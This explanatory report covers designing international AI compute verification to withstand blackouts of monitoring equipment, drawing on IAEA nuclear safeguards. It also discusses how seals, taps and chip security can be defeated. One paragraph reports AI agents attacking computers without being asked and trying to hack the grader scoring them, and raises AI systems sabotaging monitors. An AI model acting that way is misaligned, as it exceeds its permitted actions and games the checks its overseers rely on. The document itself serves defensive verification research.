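# Designing AI compute verification to survive sabotage of its monitoring equipment

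## Verifying AI compute, and what a monitoring blackout is

Compute verification means checking, from the outside, how much computing a state or company does on its AI chips and for what purpose. No international body does this yet. Researchers have proposed it so that rival powers, above all the United States and China, could agree on limits to advanced AI without relying on each other's word. Most of the proposals depend at least partly on equipment in or near the data centres being monitored, such as power meters, cameras and devices that copy the traffic between chips. This equipment can break down, and people can smash it, unplug it, withhold its data or turn away the technicians who service it.

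The host is the state or firm whose chips and data centres are monitored (technical papers call it the "prover"). The verifier is the state, group of states or agency that checks whether the host follows the rules. A monitoring blackout is a period in which the verifier receives no trustworthy data from some or all of its equipment, whatever the cause. Blackouts matter because the easiest way for a host to break an agreement undetected may be to disable the monitors and blame a fire or a power cut.

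### Chips, training and why limits target compute

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. An AI data centre has thousands of these chips, fast cables connecting them, and enough power to run them. Compute is the processing work the chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers.

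Training a model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months, constantly exchanging intermediate results. The chips process large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model, called inference, means applying the fixed weights to a request. One answer needs only a few chips for a short time, though a popular service uses a great deal of compute in total.

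Ten thousand chips that each manage 10^15 operations a second would do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days at full speed, and perhaps a third to a half of that in practice. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. So a month without monitoring is long enough to matter, even at a site that is not especially large by current standards.

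Agreements can limit compute rather than code or data because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones, while code and data are easy to copy and hard to trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this narrow supply chain as one reason to track chips rather than hunt for secret data centres. It adds that the size of a training run is sometimes a fair proxy for how dangerous the resulting model could be. Governments also care about compute because it affects national power. Feith (2026), in testimony for the US Senate's banking committee, called it the likely decisive factor in the American competition with China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data.

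The proxy is rough. Better algorithms get more out of the same FLOP, and Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could pool their work in one large distributed run. They also warn that future agreements may have to cover inference and the further training that follows a model's main run. That warning looks stronger now that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has attributed the sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right, a limit on training runs alone would miss some of the computing that drives progress, because AI systems doing research use inference.

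### Declared and undeclared computing

Declared computing is whatever the host reports, such as which cluster trained a model, with what code and data, and over which weeks. Undeclared computing is everything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of verification on this distinction, for rules that concern thousands of chips running for several months. The verifier needs to determine whether the declarations are true and the declared uses follow the rules, and whether there is any undeclared computing.

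To answer the first question, the verifier has to confirm that the models and outputs were produced the way the host says. It then has to confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, for instance that a model passed certain safety tests. One way is to repeat a sample of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

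The second question has two parts. At known data centres, the verifier can do compute accounting, which is an audit of chip-hours. Suppose a host declares that a cluster spent 60 per cent of its chip-hours serving a public model and 30 per cent on a permitted training run, and was idle for the rest. The verifier checks the declared jobs, estimates the chips' total capacity, and works out whether the unexplained remainder is big enough for a forbidden run. Accounting can't cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about, so for those Scher and Thiergart would take an inventory of chips, by inspection or at the factories, and then make sure every chip stays monitored.

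A blackout undermines both parts of verification. Nobody can account for the chip-hours that pass during it, and chips may be moved to a site the verifier doesn't know about.

Even perfect monitors could only show whether technical rules were being followed. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could prove that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, but governments would still need a separate analysis to determine whether that number addressed the danger they were worried about.

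### The nuclear model

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working analogue to AI compute verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must tell the agency how much nuclear material they have, in what form, and where. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing items and taking samples. The agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. The aim is to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth of material (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example) early enough for other governments to react.

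Like an AI verifier, IAEA inspectors ask whether a declaration is "correct" and whether it is "complete". Completeness has been harder to establish. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme alongside the material it declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, but its board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council. Baker and colleagues note that in non-proliferation practice a refusal to cooperate may itself count as a sign of a violation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal a procedural breach in itself.

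### Four kinds of blackout

A monitoring blackout is worse for AI verification than for nuclear verification in one respect. Inspectors can weigh uranium again once the cameras are back. Computing leaves much less evidence, so a chip that trained a forbidden model during the blackout looks much like one that sat idle.

The verifier's loss depends on how the data stopped. When an explosion, a fire or a person with a hammer destroys equipment, any recordings still inside it are lost, and only the data it had already sent out survives. The verifier can usually examine the wreckage, though. If the same event also destroyed the chips, the host has less computing power left, so the gap in the data is less alarming than it first seems.

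If a host switches monitoring equipment off or removes it, the devices stay intact but record nothing during that period. The host may do this openly, as a protest or a bargaining move, or quietly, hoping it will look like a fault. Putting the devices back later restores monitoring from that day on, but it cannot recover the days in between because they were never recorded.

When a host withholds data, the monitoring equipment keeps working, but the host does not share the recordings. This is the only kind of blackout that the host can undo afterwards. To do so, it must hand over the recordings, and the verifier must be able to confirm that nobody has altered them.

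Barring inspectors causes a blackout more slowly. Every device may still be transmitting on the day the host cancels their visas, but nobody can then replace a failing part, examine a seal or compare the readings with what is actually in the room. The data therefore become a little less trustworthy each month. The start date of such a blackout is hard to identify, which is a problem for any agreement that attaches consequences to one.

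These four can overlap or turn into one another, and all of them have occurred at nuclear sites in Iran since 2021. A blackout may also be partial. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of monitoring, three technical and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). If every device in a building were lost, the layers that rely on people would remain.

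The host state is the most obvious suspect in a blackout, since it may have something to hide or want a concession. A company, whose interests may differ from its government's, could also tamper with monitors to hide a computing run from its own regulators or foreign ones. A rival of the host might destroy the monitors while attacking a data centre to set back the host's AI work, or might target the monitors themselves to make the host look guilty and collapse the agreement. When the feed first goes dead, the verifier can't tell these cases from one another or from an ordinary breakdown.

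AI systems may themselves sabotage monitoring equipment, a possibility nuclear inspectors never had to consider. In an incident this summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Interfering with a scoring program is very different from disabling a treaty monitor, but a host could one day truthfully tell a verifier that no human ordered the sabotage.

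### How things stand in December 2026

Almost everything above is a proposal. No agreement in force obliges a state or a firm to let a foreign verifier put monitoring equipment on its AI chips. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that hosts could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. The main exception was the crudest method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. That could begin at once if governments allowed it. A small group of engineers has started work on the necessary hardware, as Perrigo (2026) reported in August in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

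The closest thing to compute verification in American law is the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, chiefly to China. It deals with where chips are and hardly at all with what they compute. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's three ways of locating chips: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. In the last method, a chip answers a message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast answer means that the chip is near. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking mandates "new,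 untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do it.

The bill's chances depend on the annual defence act, whose final text Congress is due to settle this month. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, gives the department up to a year to impose one, and refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman fairly objects that a host who knows when the auditors are coming can move things out beforehand. The clause most relevant to blackouts is in the bill as Cotton introduced it, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion,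 tampering or unauthorised use. That duty to report leaves open how the government should respond when a monitor stops reporting.

On 29 September, six AI firms signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to "police yourselves". Earlier that month, Amodei had gone further and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, similar to the supervisors who have long worked on the premises of banks. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

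*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and calls for legislation instead. It outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without humans to slow it), and a deliberate pace at the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework. Embedded evaluators have already started work there, but they need the company's permission to be present, so the main concern in their case is the fourth kind of blackout.

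The United States and China are talking about AI but have no verification arrangement. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The channel could be used to report a failed monitor, but there are no monitors. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026),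 includes no way to check that either side complies. In the same week, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

Researchers are ahead of their governments on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) argues that verification could widen what the two countries can agree on, and draws on their past cooperation to assess how far it might go. Amodei's plan has the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and treats the difficulty of verifying compliance as a serious obstacle.

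*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings about AI from arms control, beginning with the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, Moscow would accept three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

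## How nuclear inspectors keep continuity of knowledge

Seven inspections a year, or three, would have left most of the year without inspectors on site. IAEA inspectors face the same problem with uranium and plutonium. In 2024, by the IAEA's own count, they carried out a little over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is an average of two or three per site, and between visits the operator runs the building with no inspector present.

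Nuclear inspectors measure material once, then make it very hard for anyone to touch it without leaving a trace. As long as there is no trace, the old measurement still holds. Continuity of knowledge is the IAEA's term for an unbroken, trustworthy record that what inspectors verified has not changed or moved since. Barriers, seals, cameras and sensors, together called containment and surveillance, preserve this record between inspections. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) still treats accountancy (measuring the material and checking the operator's books) as the fundamental safeguard, and containment and surveillance as its complement. So when a seal or camera fails, inspectors can measure the material again.

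### From the first measurement to the return visit

Suppose a storeroom holds 100 cans of highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each can contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors start from the operator's list. They count the cans, weigh some, take radiation readings through the metal, and may send small samples to the agency's laboratory in Austria.

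They do not measure all 100 cans. The agency has a formula for how many are enough:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here n is the number of cans to measure and N is the number in the store. β is the probability of missing a theft that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of cans a thief would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. The agency puts that amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so D is 5. To catch such a theft nine times out of ten (β = 0.1), inspectors need to measure 100 × (1 − 0.1^0.2) cans, which rounds up to 37. For an even chance of catching it, they need to measure 13. The formula assumes that measurements are always right. In practice, inspectors split the sample between rough and precise instruments, because a can that has lost a few per cent of its contents is much harder to spot than an empty one.

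The next measure is containment, the structural features of a building, container or machine that prevent undetected access to the material. The host owns the storeroom and can walk in at any time, so the walls only have to ensure that anyone who goes in either damages something or uses a door the inspectors know about. Inspectors seal that door to its frame, so that nobody can open it without opening or breaking the seal, and they use a camera to watch the approach.

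On the return visit, an inspector examines the seal and leaves the 37 cans alone. The agency classes this as an "attributes test", a test with a yes-or-no result, which here is whether the seal shows evidence of tampering. Seals save the most work where the material is hard to reach. Many power reactors now run for about eighteen months between refuellings. When an annual inventory check falls in the middle of such a run, inspectors do not measure the fuel in the closed core. They rely on the seal they put there after the previous check and verify the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Inspectors can also seal material that nobody has verified yet, to "freeze" it in place until they have the staff or instruments to measure it.

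### Passive and active seals

A passive seal has no electronics. The IAEA's standard one, which dates from the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap on a loop of wire. The inspector snaps the cap onto its base, and unique markings inside both parts identify the seal, according to an IAEA account of its replacement. To check the seal, inspectors have to remove it, fit a new one and take the old one to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff confirm that it is intact and authentic, so the final result comes only after the inspectors have left the site.

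Enders, Baird and colleagues, who work for the agency, give this delay as one reason for wanting a seal that inspectors can verify on the spot (*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, 2021). The agency showed such a seal, which inspectors read with a handheld device, at its safeguards symposium in November 2022.

An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the seal's loop, often a fibre-optic cable, and logs every opening and closing. Cryptography protects the seal's identity and data, and the agency can read some active seals remotely.

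A broken passive seal shows that someone opened the container since the last check, which may have been months ago, while an active seal's log gives the time. But a passive seal needs no power and sends no messages, so cutting the electricity or the network doesn't affect it. A verifier worried about sabotage therefore has good reason to use both.

An intact seal doesn't prove that nobody has reached the contents of a box if the box has a hole in the back. The agency therefore requires inspectors to examine the enclosure and the way the seal attaches to it, as well as the seal itself. Some enclosures are hard to examine on every side. A spent-fuel container, for example, weighs many tonnes and would have to be lifted to see its underside. Inspectors can avoid this by running a seal between the container and something immovable. If that seal is intact, it shows that nobody has moved the container.

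Operators sometimes handle the seals themselves. Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel will need seals on transport casks about once a day for decades, too often for inspectors to attend each time. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, current practice allows an operator to apply a seal or remove it, but not both, so an inspector is present at one end of every journey.

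### How well seals resist tampering

A seal is meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it, so its value depends on whether an intruder can get past it without leaving evidence that an inspector would notice. In independent tests starting in the 1990s, a team led by the physicist Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tried to defeat a couple of hundred kinds of seal. Most were commercial products, though some were in nuclear use or under consideration for it. A practised person could defeat every kind, usually within minutes and with cheap tools. More expensive seals and electronic seals added less protection than buyers tended to assume. The team also found that many of the weaknesses had simple remedies, often just teaching inspectors which signs to look for.

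A state trying to beat a treaty seal would have specialists, as these attackers did, and more time, so it is little comfort that the attackers were experts who could practise on spare copies. The lack of a camera watching them is a better objection, because the agency often has more than a seal on the material it worries about most.

Leaving a seal in place for longer gives an adversary more time to plan, and keeping a design in service for longer lets an adversary make more use of any weakness in it. Good practice is therefore to replace individual seals regularly and retire old designs. The agency was slow by that standard, since its metal seal had been in service for about half a century before the agency had a successor ready.

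Before the agency authorises a device for use in safeguards, its staff, outside experts or both formally evaluate the device's security in a vulnerability assessment. An AI verifier could copy this step, and would probably want the outside experts to include people whose job is to defeat security equipment.

### Cameras, sensors and trust in their data

Around 2018 the agency had 24,800 seals in place, 1,563 cameras and 1,097 instruments for measuring material without opening it, according to a fact sheet on the American Nuclear Society's website. Only 137 facilities, about a tenth of the total, sent data to the agency remotely. At the rest, somebody had to visit to collect the camera recordings.

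Many of the other instruments are unattended monitoring systems. A typical one runs continuously with no inspector present and has radiation detectors or other sensors wired to a cabinet containing a computer, a power supply and sometimes a data link. At reactors that refuel while running, gamma-ray detectors count spent fuel bundles on their way to the storage pool. At other sites, detector panels beside a doorway register irradiated fuel passing through.

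Some research reactors have a monitor that measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much power the reactor has produced. From this, inspectors can work out whether the operator could have made a substantial amount of undeclared plutonium. The monitor is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a power meter on an AI data centre, because both let inspectors infer what a machine did from power measurements. If the record has a gap, though, the reactor's fuel remains as evidence, because its composition depends on how the operator ran the reactor.

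If the host state agrees, a monitoring device can transmit its data to Vienna or a regional office. It also stores a backup recording internally, so cutting the cable delays the data without destroying it. That backup can also be lost. After a 2021 attack on an Iranian workshop at Karaj, the storage unit from one wrecked camera went missing. Devices can also send regular state-of-health messages, which give the agency a chance to repair a failing device before the gap in its data grows too long.

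Inspectors need assurance that the data came from a particular device and that nobody altered them on the way. The agency uses the term "authentication" for the measures that provide this assurance. For digital data, these measures rely largely on certified algorithms, which attach a cryptographic code that only the genuine device could have produced. Encryption separately stops outsiders from reading the data, which often matters more to the host than to the inspectors.

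All this depends on a few security-critical components, such as the chip that holds the device's secret key. If someone compromises one of them, the agency's rule is that it can no longer authenticate the device's output and so cannot base independent conclusions on it, even if the pictures look normal. Unless other evidence dates the tampering, any output since an inspector last confirmed that the component was sound is presumably in doubt.

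Inspectors sometimes share equipment with national authorities and plant operators, who also need to know where their uranium is. One set of instruments costs less and intrudes less than two. The IAEA can authorise joint use only in specified situations and under a written arrangement that sets out how its own conclusions will stay independent. In 1992 it agreed with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, to share equipment and schedule inspections jointly, according to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. Sharing is easier with Euratom because it is itself an inspectorate. An AI company that let a verifier read the company's own power meters would be offering a weaker arrangement, and the verifier would need its own means of checking the meters.

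### Two measures for material that is hard to measure

Inspectors must not lose track of material that is very hard to measure again. The usual example is spent fuel in a welded steel canister, which is slow, expensive and dangerous to reopen. For such material the agency normally applies dual containment and surveillance, meaning two measures that cover the same items, such as a seal on the lid and a camera over the store. If one fails, the other preserves continuity of knowledge, so nobody has to reopen the canister. The agency has also developed software that compares the operator's declared steps with the instrument records to reveal any mismatch before the operator welds the canister shut.

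A second measure adds protection only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two measures each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If they share a power supply that causes most of their failures, the figure is closer to once in 50 years. Sabotage is worse still, because a saboteur will try to make everything fail together. A metal seal and a camera are a stronger pair than two cameras because the seal doesn't need power.

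### Significant quantities and the longest tolerable gap

The agency sets the longest time it may go between checks by estimating how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could turn that material into bomb parts.

The significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is the time needed to turn a given material into finished metal components, assuming that the factories already exist, the host has tested its processes and the rest of the weapon is ready. It excludes transport and final assembly. The agency used both to set its timeliness goals, which are its targets for how soon it should detect the loss of one significant quantity.

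| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

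The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition. They can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The goal is in effect the longest tolerable gap, counted from the last successful verification, which may be well before the cameras stopped. If inspectors checked a store of highly enriched uranium on the first of the month and the cameras fail on the 25th, they have about a week to check it again. For low-enriched uranium, they may have most of a year.

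Inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites in June 2025. In a letter of 30 July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was therefore overdue. Nearly a year after the attacks, Al-Monitor (2026) quoted an agency report that called verification "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The timeliness goal gave the agency a basis for objecting to the delay, but no way to regain access.

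The agency also misses its timeliness goals fairly often, usually for innocent reasons, so a missed deadline on its own is weak evidence of cheating. In 2000 it fully met them at 85 per cent of the 276 facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and partly met them at another 7 per cent, according to a history of safeguards by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD, 2017).

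Critics have attacked both the detection goal and the significant quantities. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that removed highly enriched uranium the day after an inspection could have finished components about three weeks before the next one. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research group, argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. It adds that 375 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium, which counts as one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, would yield nearly three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium after further enrichment.

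If the critics are right about the factor of eight, the amount a thief needs would fall from 25 kilograms to about 3, which is less than one can holds. In the storeroom with 100 cans, D would be 1 instead of 5, and inspectors would have to measure 90 cans instead of 37 for the same chance of catching the theft. An AI agreement would need its own versions of both numbers, the amount of hidden computing that matters and the time a host would need to do it, and these would be open to the same kind of dispute.

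### Why a broken seal is not proof

The agency counts evidence of tampering with its equipment as a possible anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. It also counts refusing inspectors access and any failure to reach a safeguards objective, whatever the reason.

An anomaly in a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and the agency's rule is that verifying the material itself provides the "ultimate resolution". This protects honest hosts, because seals also break when a forklift hits them or a firefighter needs to get through, and accusations would soon lose their force if every broken seal counted as a theft. A host can clear its name by letting inspectors in to measure the material, but a host that refuses stays under suspicion, however plausible its explanation.

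The rule works because uranium doesn't disappear on its own, so if someone has taken 25 kilograms, that amount will be missing from the can. An inspector can likewise check whether AI chips are still there by opening a cabinet whose seal has failed and counting them. But the count can't show what the chips computed, so an AI verifier depends far more than a nuclear inspector does on records from before and during the gap.

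### A broken seal, step by step

In the storeroom example, the 100 cans sit in ten locked cages, ten to a cage. Each cage has one metal seal, and a camera covers the aisle. Inspectors check everything on 1 March. On 12 March smoke sets off an alarm, and a firefighter cuts the seal on cage seven.

If an emergency compromises a seal, the state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "by the fastest means available". The IAEA lists this kind of emergency among its examples of a compromised seal. The state must also submit a special report, which the standard safeguards agreement requires when containment or surveillance changes unexpectedly.

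If the site transmits its data, staff in Vienna can look at the images from 1 March on before anyone travels. They check that the images are authentic and complete, and look for anybody at cage seven before and after the alarm. The footage may make the firefighter's story more or less believable, but staff can't close the case on the footage alone.

When the inspectors arrive, they collect the remains of the seal so that headquarters can confirm it is the one they fitted. They check the other nine seals, and they examine the mesh and hinges of cage seven in case someone cut the seal to distract from another way in. They also compare the operator's records with the agency's. If they can't measure the cans that day, they put a new seal on the cage so they can tell if anyone opens it before they measure them.

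The inspectors then measure the cans in cage seven, which should hold 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. The sampling formula requires measuring only four of the ten cans, but with a specific reason for suspicion the inspectors would probably measure all ten. They need to be sure the cans contain uranium, because swapping in dummies is a known way to conceal a theft. Another is to borrow material from a second site during the inspection, which the agency can counter by inspecting both sites at the same time.

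If all ten cans match the records, the inspectors fit a new seal and the anomaly is resolved. Continuity of knowledge for cage seven restarts that day. It was never lost for the other nine cages, which is one advantage of sealing in small units. The agency reports the result to the state, usually within 60 days of the inspection.

If inspectors find two cans short and nobody can explain why, the agency may determine that declared material is missing. It can then seek a special inspection, which may include places inspectors don't normally see, but it must consult the state first. If the host delays the inspectors, their deadline is about 1 April, a month after the last good check, not 12 April.

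## What AI data centre monitors record, and what a blackout destroys

Counting the chips after a gap in monitoring cannot show what they computed, so most of the verifier's evidence will be records that the monitors made before they stopped. Where those records are stored therefore matters as well as what they contain, because a fire in the server hall would also destroy a power log kept on a disk there.

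### What each layer records

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technical ones are security features inside AI chips, network taps (devices that copy the data passing through a cable), and analog sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues count a method as a layer if a full version of it could verify compliance without the others. They think cameras and satellite images don't meet this standard, so they list them among fifteen supplementary methods.

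Other researchers rely more on cameras and inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include verification devices in or beside the chips. Inspectors and cameras may be more popular only because they need no new technology.

The table below covers the six layers, with whistleblowers and interviews in one row. It also adds cameras and remote location checks. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record. Any change to the record changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

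| Layer | What it records | Who holds the record | Readiness | If it goes dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Signed certificates listing the code, data and model a chip worked with | The host, on its own servers | Vendors ship the basic features; verification needs more research | Nothing covers the gap; old certificates stay valid if copies exist |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving the site, or a sample of what chips send each other | Verifier and host both hold hashes; only the host holds the data | Parts are on sale; complete systems are at the design stage | Nothing covers the gap; the verifier can check earlier data if the host still has it |
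| Power meters and other analog sensors | Power draw, heat, electromagnetic signals | Probably a recorder on site | Simple sensors exist; the analysis has unsolved parts | Readings that never left the site may be lost |
| Cameras and gate checks | Who came in, what they touched, what equipment moved | A recorder on site, plus the verifier if the host permits transmission | Ready now | Nobody can vouch for the chips or cables since the last good image |
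| Remote location checks | How fast a chip answers a distant server | The verifier, off site | Chips need better protection for their keys | Past answers survive; a silent chip could be anywhere |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff saw and did | Staff, in their memories; the verifier, in its notes | Ready at short notice; reliability unknown | Memories survive a fire, but the host can block access to people |
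| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports, satellite images | Governments | In use | Collection continues without the host's consent |

Some AI chips hold a secret key that they can use to sign certificates about their own work, for example that a given model came from a given program and set of data. If a fire destroys the chip, its certificates can still be trusted as long as copies exist elsewhere. However, the host keeps the certificates and could delete unfavourable ones. Baker and colleagues think that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might prevent this by making certificates compulsory for every job. The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using a related feature that runs an agreed program on data neither side can read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*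 (2026) still rates certified workloads as needing research and development before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on them. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading chip companies, so a determined state probably could too.

**Taps.** "North-south" traffic crosses the boundary between a data centre and the outside world, and includes users' questions, the model's answers and the commands that start jobs. It runs over a few cables, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that tapping them would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost of the data centre. "East-west" traffic, which runs between the machines inside, is far heavier. Taps there would probably record only random samples, and would add between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent.

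A tap at the outer boundary cannot rule out a secret job whose results never left the building. Taps on the cables between racks can rule out a secret training run that needed those cables, but not work done within one rack. The effect of a blackout therefore depends on which taps fail. If only the inner taps fail, a host that trained a forbidden model during the gap would still have to get it past the outer taps or the cameras.

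Analog sensors can measure how much power a chip draws and how long it takes to do a job. If either is more than the declared job needs, the chip may also be doing something else. The most precise estimates could need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Hosts have good reason to keep sensor readings on site, because a device that reports to a foreign government might also leak secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts could restrict what monitoring devices send and in many cases disconnect them from the internet. This protects the host's secrets but leaves the only copy of the record in the building most likely to be destroyed. As a compromise, the sensor could send out a hash of each hour's readings while the host keeps the readings. They take up so little storage that the host could keep many copies.

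**Cameras.** *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats physical security as a precondition for the rest of the system. It assumes continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they handle, the cabling of the taps and the outer perimeter. Tap data is good evidence only if every cable out of the building runs through a tap, and it takes cameras, guards or inspections to show that nobody has added another cable. If the cameras fail for a weekend, the tap data is less reliable from that weekend until someone inspects the cabling again, even if the taps never stopped working.

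**Location checks.** The Chip Security Act would allow checks that time how quickly a chip answers a server. A chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that the verifier learns only a chip's rough location and doesn't have to enter the building. A chip that stops answering may be switched off, broken or in transit. When it answers again, the verifier can locate it at once but learns nothing about what it computed in the meantime.

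Many people work on a large AI project, and they can describe a blackout that no device recorded. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. But a host could limit a violation to a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems may take over enough of the engineering that fewer people know what happened. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host's cooperation, but third parties have trouble checking their findings.

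### Hashes off site, data on site

Network taps have the most developed plan for a record that survives the loss of the equipment. The verifier stores hashes of the traffic, and the host stores the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a tap of this kind at the outer boundary, and Cankaya's system overview describes a wider verification system built around the idea.

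When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the host's gateway at the data centre decrypts it, and it passes through a monitoring box on its way to the chips. The box first removes places where a message could be hidden. It overwrites adjustable fields in the packet headers, such as port numbers, with random values, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information. Neither side can choose the random values, because each commits to a number before either reveals one, and the box combines the two.

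The box then hashes the contents of a group of packets, without distinguishing a chatbot's answer from a file or a maintenance log. The hash leaves on its own optical fibre, where a splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends the same light to both parties. The host recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the box sends only hashes to the verifier. Both parties store the hash and its arrival time.

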